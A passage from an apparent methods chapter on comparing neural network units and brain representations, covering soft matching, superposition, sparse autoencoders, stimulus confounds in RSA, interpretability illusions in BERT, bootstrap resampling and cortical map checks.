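RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance all ignore rotations, so they can't show whether two networks have similar units. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) proposes a measure that can, because it is sensitive to rotation. It still ignores the order of the units, which is arbitrary.

When two layers have the same number of units, the method pairs the units one to one to maximize the average correlation within pairs. In the example above, unit 1 correlates at 0.89 with unit 3 and at −0.89 with unit 4, while unit 2 correlates at 0.45 with both. The best pairing matches unit 1 with unit 3 and unit 2 with unit 4, for an average of 0.67. Comparing the RDMs would give a perfect 1.

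For layers of different sizes, Khosla and Williams let units split their matches. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i of one layer and unit j of the other, the score is the largest possible value of

Σ tᵢⱼrᵢⱼ

where the shares tᵢⱼ can't be negative, each of the Nₓ units in the first layer gives out 1/Nₓ in total, and each of the Nᵧ units in the second receives 1/Nᵧ. They compare this to shipping goods between warehouses as cheaply as possible. The soft matching distance solves the same problem with squared distances between the units' responses as the shipping costs.

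A simpler score would match every unit to its best partner, even if that partner had already been used, but this favours large layers. Suppose two layers have three units each, with nothing in common, and a third layer contains copies of all six. The third layer is a perfect match for both of the others under the simpler score, while soft matching gives 0.5 in each case.

Khosla and Williams used their score to test whether networks converge on similar neurons or only on similar geometries. They took pairs of small image classifiers, gradually rotated one network's activations towards a random orientation and recalculated the score at each step. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers, whereas rotation would have made no difference if the neurons were arbitrary. This held for pairs of networks with different random starting weights, different architectures or different training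 images.

This is good evidence that the neurons in these networks are not arbitrary, although the match was better than chance but far from exact. Khosla and Williams suggest that elementwise nonlinearities may be the cause, but did not test this. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks also have class-selective units, even though such categories have no biological importance to them. This weakens another possible explanation, that brains have units selective for faces or food because these things matter to people.

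*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) scores soft matching and Procrustes alignment on the same scale, the average correlation between units after alignment. In the four-stimulus example, the Procrustes score is 1 and the soft matching score is 0.67, so the gap of 0.33 comes entirely from the rotation.

A researcher who wants to study particular pairs of neurons can use a stricter rule. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's closest match in the other network, and calls the neurons in these pairs Rosetta Neurons. Two neurons can be each other's closest match and still be quite different, so the correlation is worth reporting too.

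### Gaussian tuning in AlexNet

Pospisil and colleagues took their stimuli and model from studies of V4 neurons in monkeys. They showed AlexNet 362 white shapes on a black background, made by rotating 51 simple outlines. The model multiplies two Gaussians, one over the curvature of a stretch of the outline, from concave to convex, and the other over the angle of that stretch from the shape's centre. The experimenters chose these axes, so this is an ordinary encoding model and not a representational tuning model, but it shows how well Gaussians fit network units.

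The model fitted many units well. One unit in the second layer preferred sharp points at the upper left, and its responses correlated with the model's predictions at 0.78, so the model explained 61 per cent of their variance. Two controls support these fits. In an untrained copy of the network, only about 14 per cent of units had correlations above 0.5, and none reached the highest correlations in the trained network. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99 per cent of the resulting correlations were below 0.07, and 99 per cent of the original correlations were above it.

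The good fits did not establish what the units respond to. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the second-layer unit still responded at 87 per cent of its maximum strength, but its new responses were almost uncorrelated with the old ones. Photographs showed that the unit responded to lines at a particular angle, wherever they fell on an object, and shapes with a point at the upper left happen to contain such lines. Units in deeper layers kept their preferences much better when the shapes moved.

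In the deepest layers, the shapes drove units much less strongly than photographs did. For the ten units per layer that best combined curvature tuning with tolerance to movement, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in layers two to four, and more than eight times the response in the final layer. The final layer has one unit per category, and its best-fitting units included those for red wolves and ping-pong balls. A preference for pointed or rounded tops makes sense for these categories but describes only part of what drives the units. The fit also covers only units that responded to a suitable range of shapes. Across the network, 13 per cent of units responded to none of the shapes and 7 per cent to only one.

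### Mixed units in a face network

A 2020 study of a network trained to identify faces found much less order in single units. The researchers ran 22,357 images of 3,531 people through the network and examined its 512-unit layer just before the output. They measured how much of each unit's variance depended on the person's identity, gender and viewing angle.

Identity explained 69 per cent of a unit's variance on average, and at least 66 per cent in every unit. With only about six images per person, the averages for 3,531 people would explain about 16 per cent of the variance even in a unit that responded at random, so the identity figure is inflated but still well above chance. It also includes any effect of gender, since each person had one gender label. About 72 per cent of units also distinguished gender and 55 per cent distinguished viewing angle, but only weakly.

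The researchers then ran PCA on the layer. The directions that explained the most variance carried most of the information about identity, while gender and viewing angle depended mainly on later directions. All 512 units had a similar mixture of these directions, so it would have been wrong to name a unit after one property, even though the properties were largely separate in the layer as a whole. Units 3 and 4 are a smaller example of the same situation.

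The result is compatible with the later evidence that networks converge on similar neurons, because a neuron can mix the same properties in the same proportions in two networks. Soft matching would then score the match highly, although no simple name would fit the neuron. Later work has also looked for separation in whole layers. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* reports that the models most similar to the brain could preserve details of a scene without interfering with object identification. This happens when, for instance, a change of background moves the response pattern along different directions from a change of object. These directions don't have to line up with units.

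### Superposition

Rotating a layer's axes gives as many directions as the layer has units. A layer may store more features than it has units through superposition, in which features share units. In matrix form, this is y = Az, where z lists the strengths of n features, y lists the responses of m units, and m is smaller than n.

Suppose two units store three features. A dog produces the pattern (1, 0), a bicycle (0, 1) and a lorry (1, 1). If only one of them appears at a time, the pattern identifies it. But a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle produces (1, 1), the same pattern as a lorry. The arrangement works only if such combinations are rare, or more generally if few features are active at once.

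The first unit now responds equally to dogs and lorries, which are at opposite corners of the original map, so a single circular Gaussian fits it badly. A researcher can add a second Gaussian, which on a flat map requires four more parameters: two for its centre, one for its width and one for its height. It helps to first mark on the map the stimuli that produce the highest responses and see whether they form more than one group.

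Superposition also distorts the map. The dog and the lorry are 1 apart in this layer, as are the bicycle and the lorry, while the dog and the bicycle are 1.41 apart. If each feature had its own unit, all three distances would be 1.41. The lorry is closer to the others only because it shares units with them, so its closeness to the dog does not reflect a property that lorries and dogs have in common.

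### Sparse autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition by rewriting each activation pattern as a combination of a few active features. These features, called latents, are another kind of unit to which one can fit a tuning function. In a common version, the latents and the reconstruction are

z = TopK(Ey) and ŷ = Dz

where y is the original pattern, E and D are matrices of weights, and TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts E and D to minimise ‖y − ŷ‖², the squared error of the reconstruction.

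Compressed sensing gives reason to hope that this can work. If the layer stores the features in random directions, and no more than k of the n features are active at once, the number of units needed to recover them perfectly is roughly proportional to k ln(n/k). For 10 active features out of 10,000, k ln(n/k) is about 69, so a layer with several hundred units might be enough.

In practice, two autoencoders trained on the same data can find different features. One may split a broad feature into several narrow ones, or a specific latent may take over cases that a general one should cover. A tuning function fitted to a latent therefore describes how one autoencoder divides the activity, so it is worth checking whether a second training run produces a similar latent.

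Fitting a latent also takes more stimuli than fitting a neuron. If a latent is active for one stimulus in a thousand, a set of 10,000 gives only ten non-zero responses to fit a five-parameter Gaussian. Researchers can add stimuli similar to those that activate the latent, but this selection affects the result.

### How superposition lowers alignment scores

Two networks can store the same features in different combinations of units. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives how this affects RSA, CKA and linear regression. All three scores depend on the matrix AᵀA, which records how much the features overlap in the units. If two networks with m units each store the same n features in unrelated random directions, their RSA and CKA scores are about m/n when m is much smaller than n. For example, two 100-unit layers that store the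 same 1,000 features this way would score only about 0.1.

Liu and colleagues also found that the scores can rank networks in the wrong order. In their simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features sometimes scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs that shared all of them packed their features into fewer units. However, the formula assumes that the features are uncorrelated and that the two networks' arrangements of them are unrelated. The finding that networks converge on similar neurons suggests that real arrangements are at least partly related, which would make the distortion smaller.

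Superposition can also lower soft matching scores. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that if one network has a unit for a single feature and the other has only units that mix n features equally, the best correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. They then trained pairs of small networks to store up to 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. When the two networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights, they arranged their shared features differently. Replacing units with autoencoder latents raised the soft matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 units but lowered it for those with 8, possibly because the two 8-unit networks had few features in common.

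The evidence from full-sized networks is less clear. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of image models and found that one model's latents usually predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw units did. But they trained the latents to reconstruct both models' activations and used twice as many latents as units, so the latents had an advantage with or without superposition.

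Longon and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each network, which is a fairer test. For two copies of the image classifier ResNet50, using latents instead of units raised the soft matching score in a deep layer and lowered it in an intermediate one. For two vision transformers, it raised the score in both layers. With linear regression, the first network's latents generally predicted the second network's units better than the first network's units did, but predicting latents from latents usually gave worse scores than predicting units from units. The researchers attribute the worse scores to the autoencoders' reconstruction errors, which accumulate when both networks' activations pass through an autoencoder.

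In one person, latents also improved predictions of brain scans by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for a vision transformer, with similar patterns in three others. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have built new features instead of recovering ones the networks already had. A better score with latents is therefore evidence that they are useful for comparison, but doesn't show that they are the network's own units.

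## Choosing the stimuli

Any unit's tuning function describes its responses over a map, and the axes of that map depend on the stimuli as much as on the network. On the map of the dog, horse, bicycle and lorry, the first axis was the difference between animals and vehicles. Suppose a researcher adds photographs of a house and a coin. Unit A's response to both is 2, halfway between its responses to animals and vehicles. Unit B, which responds more to larger things, has a response of 5 to the house and −1 to the coin. This puts the house at (0, 3) and the coin at (0, −3).

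| | Four stimuli | Six stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares, animal or vehicle | 16 | 16 |
| Sum of squares, size | 4 | 22 |
| First axis | animal or vehicle (80 per cent) | size (58 per cent) |

Size is now the first axis, although the network and the distances between the original stimuli are the same. This matters most to a researcher who keeps only the first dimension. A straight line fitted to unit A's responses along that dimension explains all of their variance with four stimuli and none with six. The researcher could keep the old axes by using the projection formula to place the house and the coin on the finished map, but those axes reflect the original choice of four stimuli.

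### Four faults in a stimulus set

If a property hardly varies across the stimuli, the analysis can miss units that respond to it. Unit C seemed to carry no information because it responded equally to the first four stimuli, but in an earlier example a motorcycle raised its response from 2 to 5. Similarly, using only daytime photographs could hide units that respond to darkness, and using only polite questions could hide units that respond to rudeness. A missing axis for a property is evidence about the network only if the stimuli varied in that property.

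Two properties may vary together across the stimuli. Suppose the set contains only dogs, cats, lorries and buses, so every animal is small and every vehicle is large. One network has only unit A, which responds to animals, and another has only unit B, which responds to size. Their RDMs correlate perfectly, even though the units respond to different properties. With the dog, horse, bicycle and lorry instead, the correlation is −0.5. It is negative because any two of these stimuli that match in one property differ in the other. With many small animals, large animals, small vehicles and large vehicles, the correlation would be close to zero.

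A similar confound arose in the study of shape tuning in AlexNet, where a unit seemed to be tuned to points at the upper left because shapes with such points also contained lines at a particular angle. In the odd-one-out study by Mahner and colleagues, cages and mesh had high weights on the network dimension that best matched the human "animal" dimension, perhaps because cages and animals often appear in the same photographs.

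The sampling may be uneven. Suppose the researcher uses 20 photographs of dogs, 20 of horses, one of a bicycle and one of a lorry, and each evokes the same pattern as the original stimulus of its kind. The sum of squares rises to 42 for size but only to 30.5 for animal or vehicle, because nearly all the stimuli are animals and lie close to the mean, so size becomes the first axis again. Uneven sampling is the easiest fault to correct, because averaging the patterns for each kind of object before building the map restores the original four points.

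Finally, the range of stimuli may be too narrow to show where a tuning function peaks. Suppose a unit's response is a Gaussian function of size, with its centre at 3 and a width of 2. At the two sizes in the original set, −1 and 1, it responds at 14 and 61 per cent of its maximum, so its response appears to keep rising with size. The house evokes the maximum response, but only a larger object would reveal the decline beyond the peak.

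Testing on held-out stimuli from the same collection doesn't expose any of these faults. A model that uses category to explain responses driven by size will still accurately predict responses to new small animals and new large vehicles.

### A single pixel as a confound

A confound is a property that varies together with the one of interest. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) studied how confounds affect RSA. They call it a "mimic effect" when systems that use different features get a high similarity score, and a "modulation effect" when the score changes with the test stimuli.

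Their first simulation shows both effects with points on a plane. The similarity of two points depends on the straight-line distance between them in one system and on the angle between them, measured from the origin, in the other. One data set has 50 points around (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1), while another has 50 around (1, 1) and 50 around (8, 8). The cluster centres are 9.9 apart in both data sets, but the angle between them is 76 degrees in the first and zero in the second. The two systems therefore have highly correlated geometries on the first data set and weakly correlated ones on the second.

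Dujmović and colleagues then used VGG-16, the image classifier from the odd-one-out study. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained other copies on the same photographs with one pixel altered in each, at a position that indicated the category. These copies classified the altered photographs perfectly but performed near chance on the originals, so they had learned to rely on the pixel.

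In one version, the researchers arranged the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them correlated at more than 0.90 with the distances between categories in the normal network. When the test images included the pixel, the RSA score between this copy and the normal network was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel distances were unrelated or opposite to the normal network's distances. On the original photographs, every copy that relied on the pixel scored low.

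Two further experiments used brain data:

| Compared with | Images | Added clue | Placement of the clue | RSA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, 10 categories | one pixel | matched the network's category distances | close to that of two normal networks |
| Inferior temporal cortex of two macaques | 3,200 images, 8 categories | white patch, 5 × 5 pixels | matched the monkeys' category distances | equal to that of a normal network |
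| Human inferior temporal cortex | 910 images, 6 categories | one pixel | followed the category hierarchy | equal to that of a normal network |

The first two comparisons show only that a misleading match is possible, because the researchers arranged the clues to copy the geometry they were testing against. The first also used only the five most typical images from each category, so differences within a category could do little to lower the score.

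The human comparison is more worrying because the researchers placed the pixels without using the brain data. They put the pixels for animate categories near each other, with face pixels closer together than body pixels, and averaged the results over five such arrangements. Random positions gave a significantly lower score. Many real features could follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats, for instance, resemble each other more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture, so networks that rely on different features could all match the brain.

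Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that confounds produced any published match. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they argue that current data sets probably do contain such confounds, but their evidence still comes from simulations.

One check is to compute the correlation separately within each category. The pixel is in the same place in every image of a category, so it can't help a network tell two faces apart. The 92 test images in the human comparison are the ones Kriegeskorte and colleagues used to compare monkeys with people. In that study, the match between the species persisted when only animate objects were compared, although that match may partly reflect the division into faces and bodies. The match was much weaker among inanimate objects and absent among human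 faces, which is a modulation effect in real data.

Scores based on predicting responses have a similar weakness. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, ran a controlled experiment on the macaque data to find which visual features allow networks to predict the recordings. They conclude that prediction accuracy is not a good measure of how closely a network resembles the inferior temporal cortex.

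### Shared geometry and shared mechanism

A defender of RSA can reply that the method compares geometries and is not meant to show that two systems share a mechanism. Some philosophers, called holists, go further and argue that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. On their view, two systems with the same distances between stimuli represent those stimuli in the same way by definition, even if one relies on shape and the other on a pixel.

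In an earlier version of their paper, *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (2022), Dujmović and colleagues accepted that their results were not a problem for holists. In the 2023 version, they argue that the results should interest holists too, because the similarity between two geometries changes with the stimuli.

The reply answers the mimic effect if researchers claim only that two networks share a geometry. It doesn't answer the modulation effect, because that claim is incomplete until researchers specify the stimuli. The reply also offers little help to someone who wants to know what a network encodes, because that person needs to distinguish shape from a pixel even if the two produce the same map.

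The 2022 version distinguishes rejecting models from selecting them. A correct model has to reproduce the system's geometry, so a low score counts against a model, but a high score doesn't show that a model is correct, because other models may score just as well. For example, *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* used RSA to compare nine image networks, with between 8 and 201 layers, to scans of the human inferior temporal cortex. If such different networks all predict the same scans, the images in the experiment do little to help researchers choose between them.

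*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proposes comparing only the information that matters for a task, citing conflicting results from earlier comparisons. It uses monkey recordings and image classifiers. A decoder first classifies the images from each system's activity. The measure is the correlation, image by image, between the decisions decoded from the two systems.

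This could help with the pixel problem if the researcher calculates the correlation within one category. The pixel is the same in every dog image, so it wouldn't make some dogs easier to classify than others. For a network that relies on shape, some dogs would be easier than others, so its correlation with a network that relies on the pixel would be low. However, a confound that varies between dog images, such as the amount of grass in the background, could still make two different networks look alike.

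In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), Bowers and colleagues also dispute the common view that image networks are the best models of biological vision. That view rests partly on how accurately the networks classify photographs and how well they predict people's errors. A researcher who only wants to interpret a network needn't take a side, but the confounds affect that research too.

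### One neuron with several apparent meanings

The choice of stimuli also affects studies of single units. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from 2018, and recorded the final layer's hidden state at a special token that BERT adds to every input. To interpret a neuron, they read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

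Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three collections:

| Collection | Sentences in the collection | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for answering questions | 58,645 | begin with a date and describe an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | describe someone taking out a document, card or radio |

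The researchers checked how common this was. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random samples. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, but in only 14 per cent of the random samples. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

The same annotators found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions. A direction is therefore not necessarily a natural unit just because its ten top sentences are easy to describe. This fits the point that a single dimension of a transformer's hidden state has no special role in the network's design.

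Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The collections occupy different regions of the activation space, and a linear classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. Sentences close together in that space tend to have similar content, so the most extreme sentences in any direction may share a topic. Finally, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 in 25 directions.

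Unit B from the small activation matrix shows how researchers can give conflicting names to a unit with a single tuning function. It responds most to the horse among the animals and to the lorry among the vehicles. Two researchers, one using only animals and the other only vehicles, might call it a horse unit and a lorry unit. If they put all four stimuli on one map, they would see that it responds to size. Neuron 221 may likewise respond to something that all three kinds of sentence share, or its responses may not match any single property that a person would recognise.

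The study found some evidence of consistent meanings. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the sentences in a collection into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Between 23 and 30 per cent of combinations of neuron and word passed this test in a single collection, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent passed in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the trends in one collection were not consistent across the others. The true share may be higher, because a single irregular count in any collection is enough to fail the test.

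Looking only at each collection's top ten sentences also hides how strongly they activate the neuron. For 62 per cent of the pairs of collections, every sentence in one top ten activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence in the other, so the second collection's best examples were only moderate by comparison. Fitting a tuning function to every sentence from all the collections together would preserve this information.

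BERT is much smaller than current language models, but newer models show a related effect. In a 2025 study by Tiblias and colleagues, the same dates formed a circle for one question and clusters for another. This difference was real, because the hidden states themselves changed with the question. So when two stimulus sets give different results, the cause can be a mistake in interpretation or a real property of the network. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) raises the same concern about applying simplified models of a network to new data.

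### Crossing properties

The most direct way to remove a confound is to cross the properties by including every combination of them. The dog, horse, bicycle and lorry are a crossed set, because each kind of object comes in both sizes. If a unit's response differs between large and small stimuli in such a set, the difference can't come from one size having more vehicles. Carlin and Kriegeskorte crossed distinctiveness, identity and viewpoint in their face stimuli.

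The number of photographs needed to cover every combination of properties rises quickly with the number of properties. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, so 20 photographs of each comes to 20,480. A network can process that many easily, but someone has to find or make them. Some combinations also don't exist in the world. A lorry the size of a coin would have to be a toy, and toys differ from real lorries in other ways.

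Crossing also breaks associations that a network may have learned. If most vehicles in its training data were large, a stimulus set with equal numbers of large and small vehicles is unlike its usual input. The map may then show clearly which properties the network can distinguish, but not how its activations vary in ordinary use.

Researchers can independently vary only the properties they have thought of, and Dujmović and colleagues stress that natural photographs may contain unknown confounds. They know of no statistical method that removes such confounds completely. If researchers suspect a particular property, such as brightness, they can build an RDM from the brightness of each image and compare it with the network's RDM. A high correlation is a reason to vary brightness independently in the next experiment. Regression can sometimes separate the effects of brightness and the property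 of interest in the existing data, but not if the two always vary together.

### Stimuli that make models disagree

When only a few explanations remain, it is more efficient to look for stimuli about which they make different predictions. If every animal in a set is small and every vehicle is large, "responds to vehicles" and "responds to large things" predict the same responses. Adding a horse and a bicycle is enough to tell them apart, because the horse is larger but only the bicycle is a vehicle.

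Dujmović and colleagues recommend extending this idea by using "controversial stimuli", which Golan and colleagues (2020) designed so that different models produce different responses to the same image. Such stimuli can also distinguish between tuning functions. For the unit centred on the lorry, the Gaussian and the best-fitting plane predicted similar responses to the motorcycle. At (6, 3), well beyond the lorry, the Gaussian predicts 0.08 and the plane predicts 1.84, so a single stimulus there would be enough to decide between them.

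If no photograph lies at (6, 3), the researcher can try to make an image that does by starting with a picture of a lorry and repeatedly adjusting its pixels to move it towards that point. The map should be built from units other than those being tested, because otherwise the search might reach the point by changing the response that the researcher wants to test.

The adjusted image may also change along axes that the map omits, so the leftover distance is worth reporting here too. The image may also look unlike anything the network would receive. This method is harder to apply to text because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts.

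### Natural inputs and a second set

A researcher can sample stimuli from the data the network receives in use instead of designing them. The axes then show which differences account for most of the variation in the network's everyday activations. This is sensible for describing a deployed model's ordinary behaviour, but it preserves every confound in those data.

A random sample also gives little information about rare inputs. If one request in 10,000 is about a particular subject, a random sample of 10,000 requests has a 37 per cent chance of including none about that subject. The researcher can add examples of the rare subject and give them less weight when calculating the axes, but only for subjects the researcher already knows are important.

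Bolukbasi and colleagues' main recommendation is to repeat the analysis on a second set of stimuli. In the 2022 version of their paper, Dujmović and colleagues similarly ask for high scores on very different data sets, including some designed to avoid confounds, before anyone draws a strong conclusion. They cite Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who found that a match between the order of a network's layers and the order of the brain's visual areas did not hold for some natural and artificial images.

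A researcher can repeat the analysis with a second set of stimuli in two ways. One is to place the second set on the first map, which tests whether the fitted tuning functions still predict the units' responses. The other is to build a new map from the second set, which tests whether the same axes appear. The results may differ, as in the example of the house and the coin, because a tuning function over both dimensions could remain accurate even if the order of the axes changes.

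The second set should differ from the first in ways that might matter. Drawings test a map built from photographs better than more photographs do, because two photograph collections may share the same confound. If the results disagree, the researcher has to work out why, which may still require a crossed set.

### Resampling the stimuli

Even a well-designed set is only a sample of the stimuli a researcher could have used. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt et al., 2023) presents methods for estimating how much an RSA result would change with a new sample of stimuli. Simply averaging results can't provide this estimate, because every stimulus contributes to many distances in the RDM.

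Researchers use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty due to the choice of stimuli. They draw a new set of the same size from the original stimuli with replacement, so some stimuli can appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate the result, leaving out the distances between copies of the same stimulus. After many repetitions of this process, the spread of the results gives the estimate.

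The same procedure can show whether the order of a map's axes is stable. In about 35 per cent of resamples of the six stimuli above, the house and the coin together appear at most once. In those resamples, the distinction between animals and vehicles usually becomes the first axis again. With only these six stimuli, it would be unwise to call size the network's main dimension.

Brain studies also sample people, and resampling people and stimuli together overestimates the uncertainty. Suppose the choice of stimuli contributes a variance of 2, the choice of people contributes 1, and measurement noise contributes 1, for a true total of 4. Resampling only stimuli gives 3 and resampling only people gives 2, because the noise is part of both estimates. Resampling both gives 6, because it counts the noise three times. Apart from small correction factors, the remedy is

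V = 2(V_stimuli + V_people) − V_both

which gives 2 × (3 + 2) − 6 = 4. Schütt and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data from deep networks, and on real recordings from mice and people, by checking whether conclusions from part of the data held for the whole. They report that the conclusions generalised correctly.

A single network with fixed weights has no people to sample and no measurement noise, so resampling the stimuli is enough. A claim about a type of network requires several copies trained from different random starting weights. Those copies can take the place of the people in the formula. The noise term then represents stimulus-dependent differences between copies.

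Models with adjustable parameters also need separate stimuli for fitting and testing. Schütt and colleagues set the minimum at six stimuli in two groups of three, since three stimuli give only three distances to compare. They use three groups for 12 or more stimuli, four for 24 or more, and five for 40 or more, but describe these numbers as ad hoc. The test uses only distances between stimuli in the same group. With 40 stimuli in five groups of eight, that is 140 of the 780 distances, so the result can depend heavily on the grouping. Repeating the test with different random groupings reduces this problem but takes more computation.

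All these methods treat the stimuli as a random sample from some population, which the researcher should specify. If the original set contains only small animals and large vehicles, every bootstrap resample will too. The result would then appear very certain, even though including large animals, such as horses, could overturn it.

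## Checking a fit when units have no anatomical layout

A tuning function can predict new stimuli well and still misdescribe the unit, for example by treating a response to size as a response to animals. Brain researchers can also check a fit against the voxels' positions in the tissue. Preferences in visual cortex tend to change gradually from place to place, and a representational tuning model doesn't use the voxels' positions. If neighbouring voxels have neighbouring centres on the similarity space, the centres are therefore less likely to be accidents of the fitting. Most network units have no comparable position, so fitting the model to a network requires other checks.

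### Distance on the cortex

Suppose three voxels lie in a row, 2 millimetres apart, with fitted centres at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0). On the cortex, the distance is 2 between the first and second voxels, 2 between the second and third, and 4 between the first and third. The distances between their centres are the same, so the two sets correlate perfectly. If the second and third voxels exchange centres, the distances between centres become 4, 2 and 2, and the correlation drops to −0.5.

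Bergey and colleagues computed this correlation across pairs of voxels in each visual region of each hemisphere. The supplementary tables for the 2026 preprint give detailed results for the version in which each region supplies its own map. V2 and V3 are each split in two, so there are 14 areas in each of the eight people's 16 hemispheres, or 224 tests. Of these, 217 are significant after correction for multiple testing. The correlations range from −0.006 to 0.56, and all but one are positive.

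The count of 217 is less reliable than the correlations. For the right hemispheres, the p-values in this table are almost identical to those in the table for the between-region version, although the correlations differ. In one person's right VO-1, for instance, a within-region correlation of 0.143 has a p-value of 0.065, while a between-region correlation of 0.029 has a p-value of 0.064. Both come from 4,666 measurements, so the larger correlation should have a far smaller p-value. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the between-region p-values into the wrong table. In the left hemispheres, where the p-values do differ between the tables, 108 of the 112 within-region tests are significant.

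Even correct p-values would be hard to interpret, because pairs of voxels are not independent. A thousand voxels form 499,500 pairs, and each voxel belongs to 999 of them, so one badly fitted centre changes 999 distances. Shuffling the centres among the voxels many times gives a fairer comparison, because every shuffle has the same dependence between pairs. A simpler check is to count how many people have a positive correlation. In 13 of the 14 areas, all eight people have one in both hemispheres. If each person's correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, all eight would be positive with a probability of 1 in 256. This is good evidence that the centres change gradually across most of these areas, whatever the reason.

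### Why neighbours can agree

Shared noise is one possible reason that neighbouring voxels get similar centres. Two neighbouring voxels might each respond equally to every photograph. If blood flow through both happens to rise while the lorry is on the screen, both fits will still place a centre at the lorry. These fits will score poorly when tested on a later presentation, but their centres won't move. Taking the map from another region doesn't help either, because the model still fits both centres to the same noise.

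The results are consistent with this concern. Averaged over the 16 hemispheres, the correlations are between 0.30 and 0.36 in the two parts of V2 and the two parts of V3, where the within-region model doesn't predict responses significantly better than zero. They average only 0.18 to 0.25 in the four regions where it does (V1, LO-2, TO-1 and PHC-2). The 2025 abstract also notes that the correlations do not closely follow the quality of the fit across regions. Bergey and colleagues take this as evidence that the well-fitting models aren't just picking up the layout of the visual field. It also means that a region can pass the check even when the model doesn't predict its responses, which limits how much passing can support a fit.

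Visual field position may still explain some of the smoothness. Neighbouring voxels receive input from neighbouring parts of the photograph, so their responses could be similar for that reason alone. In the 2026 tables, the first coordinate of the fitted centre correlates significantly with distance from the centre of gaze in 142 of 224 tests. The correlation reaches −0.80 in part of one person's V3, but another person has only three significant results out of 28. A researcher can test this explanation by checking whether, among voxels with similar receptive field positions, those closer together still have more similar fitted centres.

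Repeated measurements help to rule out shared noise. If one voxel's centre is estimated from the first presentation of the photographs and its neighbour's from the second, a chance rise in blood flow can't affect both estimates. *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain* has data of this kind, because it fitted each voxel's number preference separately for each scanning run, and separately for integers and fractions. It then tested whether voxels that prefer similar magnitudes lie close together in either format. Separate runs don't help when a vein drains several voxels, because it mixes their signals in the same way every time.

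Using all pairs of voxels does avoid a problem with an older method. *High-field fMRI at 7 Tesla reveals topographic responses tuned to number* describes how researchers used to draw the start, end and borders of a map by hand, then average the preferred number at each distance from start to end. If they drew the map after seeing the preferences, they could find a progression in smooth noise.

### The layout that a network has

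Software stores a layer's units in an arbitrary order. Swapping two channels, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect channels 17 and 18 to have similar centres just because their numbers are adjacent.

A network's layers do have a fixed order, so a researcher can test whether tuning changes steadily from early to late layers. The fitted hills narrow from the back of the brain to the front, which might suggest such a trend. The test requires one map for all the layers, because widths on different maps aren't comparable.

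In a convolutional network, each channel has a response for every position in the image. Neighbouring positions apply the same weights to overlapping patches of the image, so their responses will be similar even before training. Fitted centres that vary smoothly across positions are therefore not evidence that the fit is good.

Transformers divide part of each layer into attention heads, groups of units that combine information from different tokens. Although the order of the heads is arbitrary, the grouping of units into heads is not, so one could test whether centres within a head are more alike than centres in random groups of the same size. This tests the heads rather than the individual dimensions inside them, which can usually be rotated within a head without changing the output.

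A network's weights record its wiring exactly, which no human brain scan can do. A unit's incoming weights are of little use as a check, because they produce the responses that the tuning function describes. Its outgoing weights are more informative because, in a feedforward network, they do not affect the unit's own response, just as a voxel's position does not affect the fit. If units with nearby centres also have similar outgoing weights, their activations have similar effects on later layers, and the closeness of their centres is less likely to be an artefact.

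A weak relationship of this kind seems to exist in at least one small network. In a study of digit recognition discussed below, researchers treated two units in the last hidden layer as connected if their weights were similar enough. They then measured whether connected units tended to prefer the same digit, on a scale where 0 means no tendency and 1 means they always do. The average over 20 ordinary networks was 0.077, so there is little reason to expect wiring to follow tuning as closely as position sometimes does on the cortex.

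Networks also allow a form of replication that brains do not. Anyone with the training data and enough computing power can retrain a network from new random weights, but nobody can regrow a person's visual cortex from a different starting point.

### Networks with an added layout

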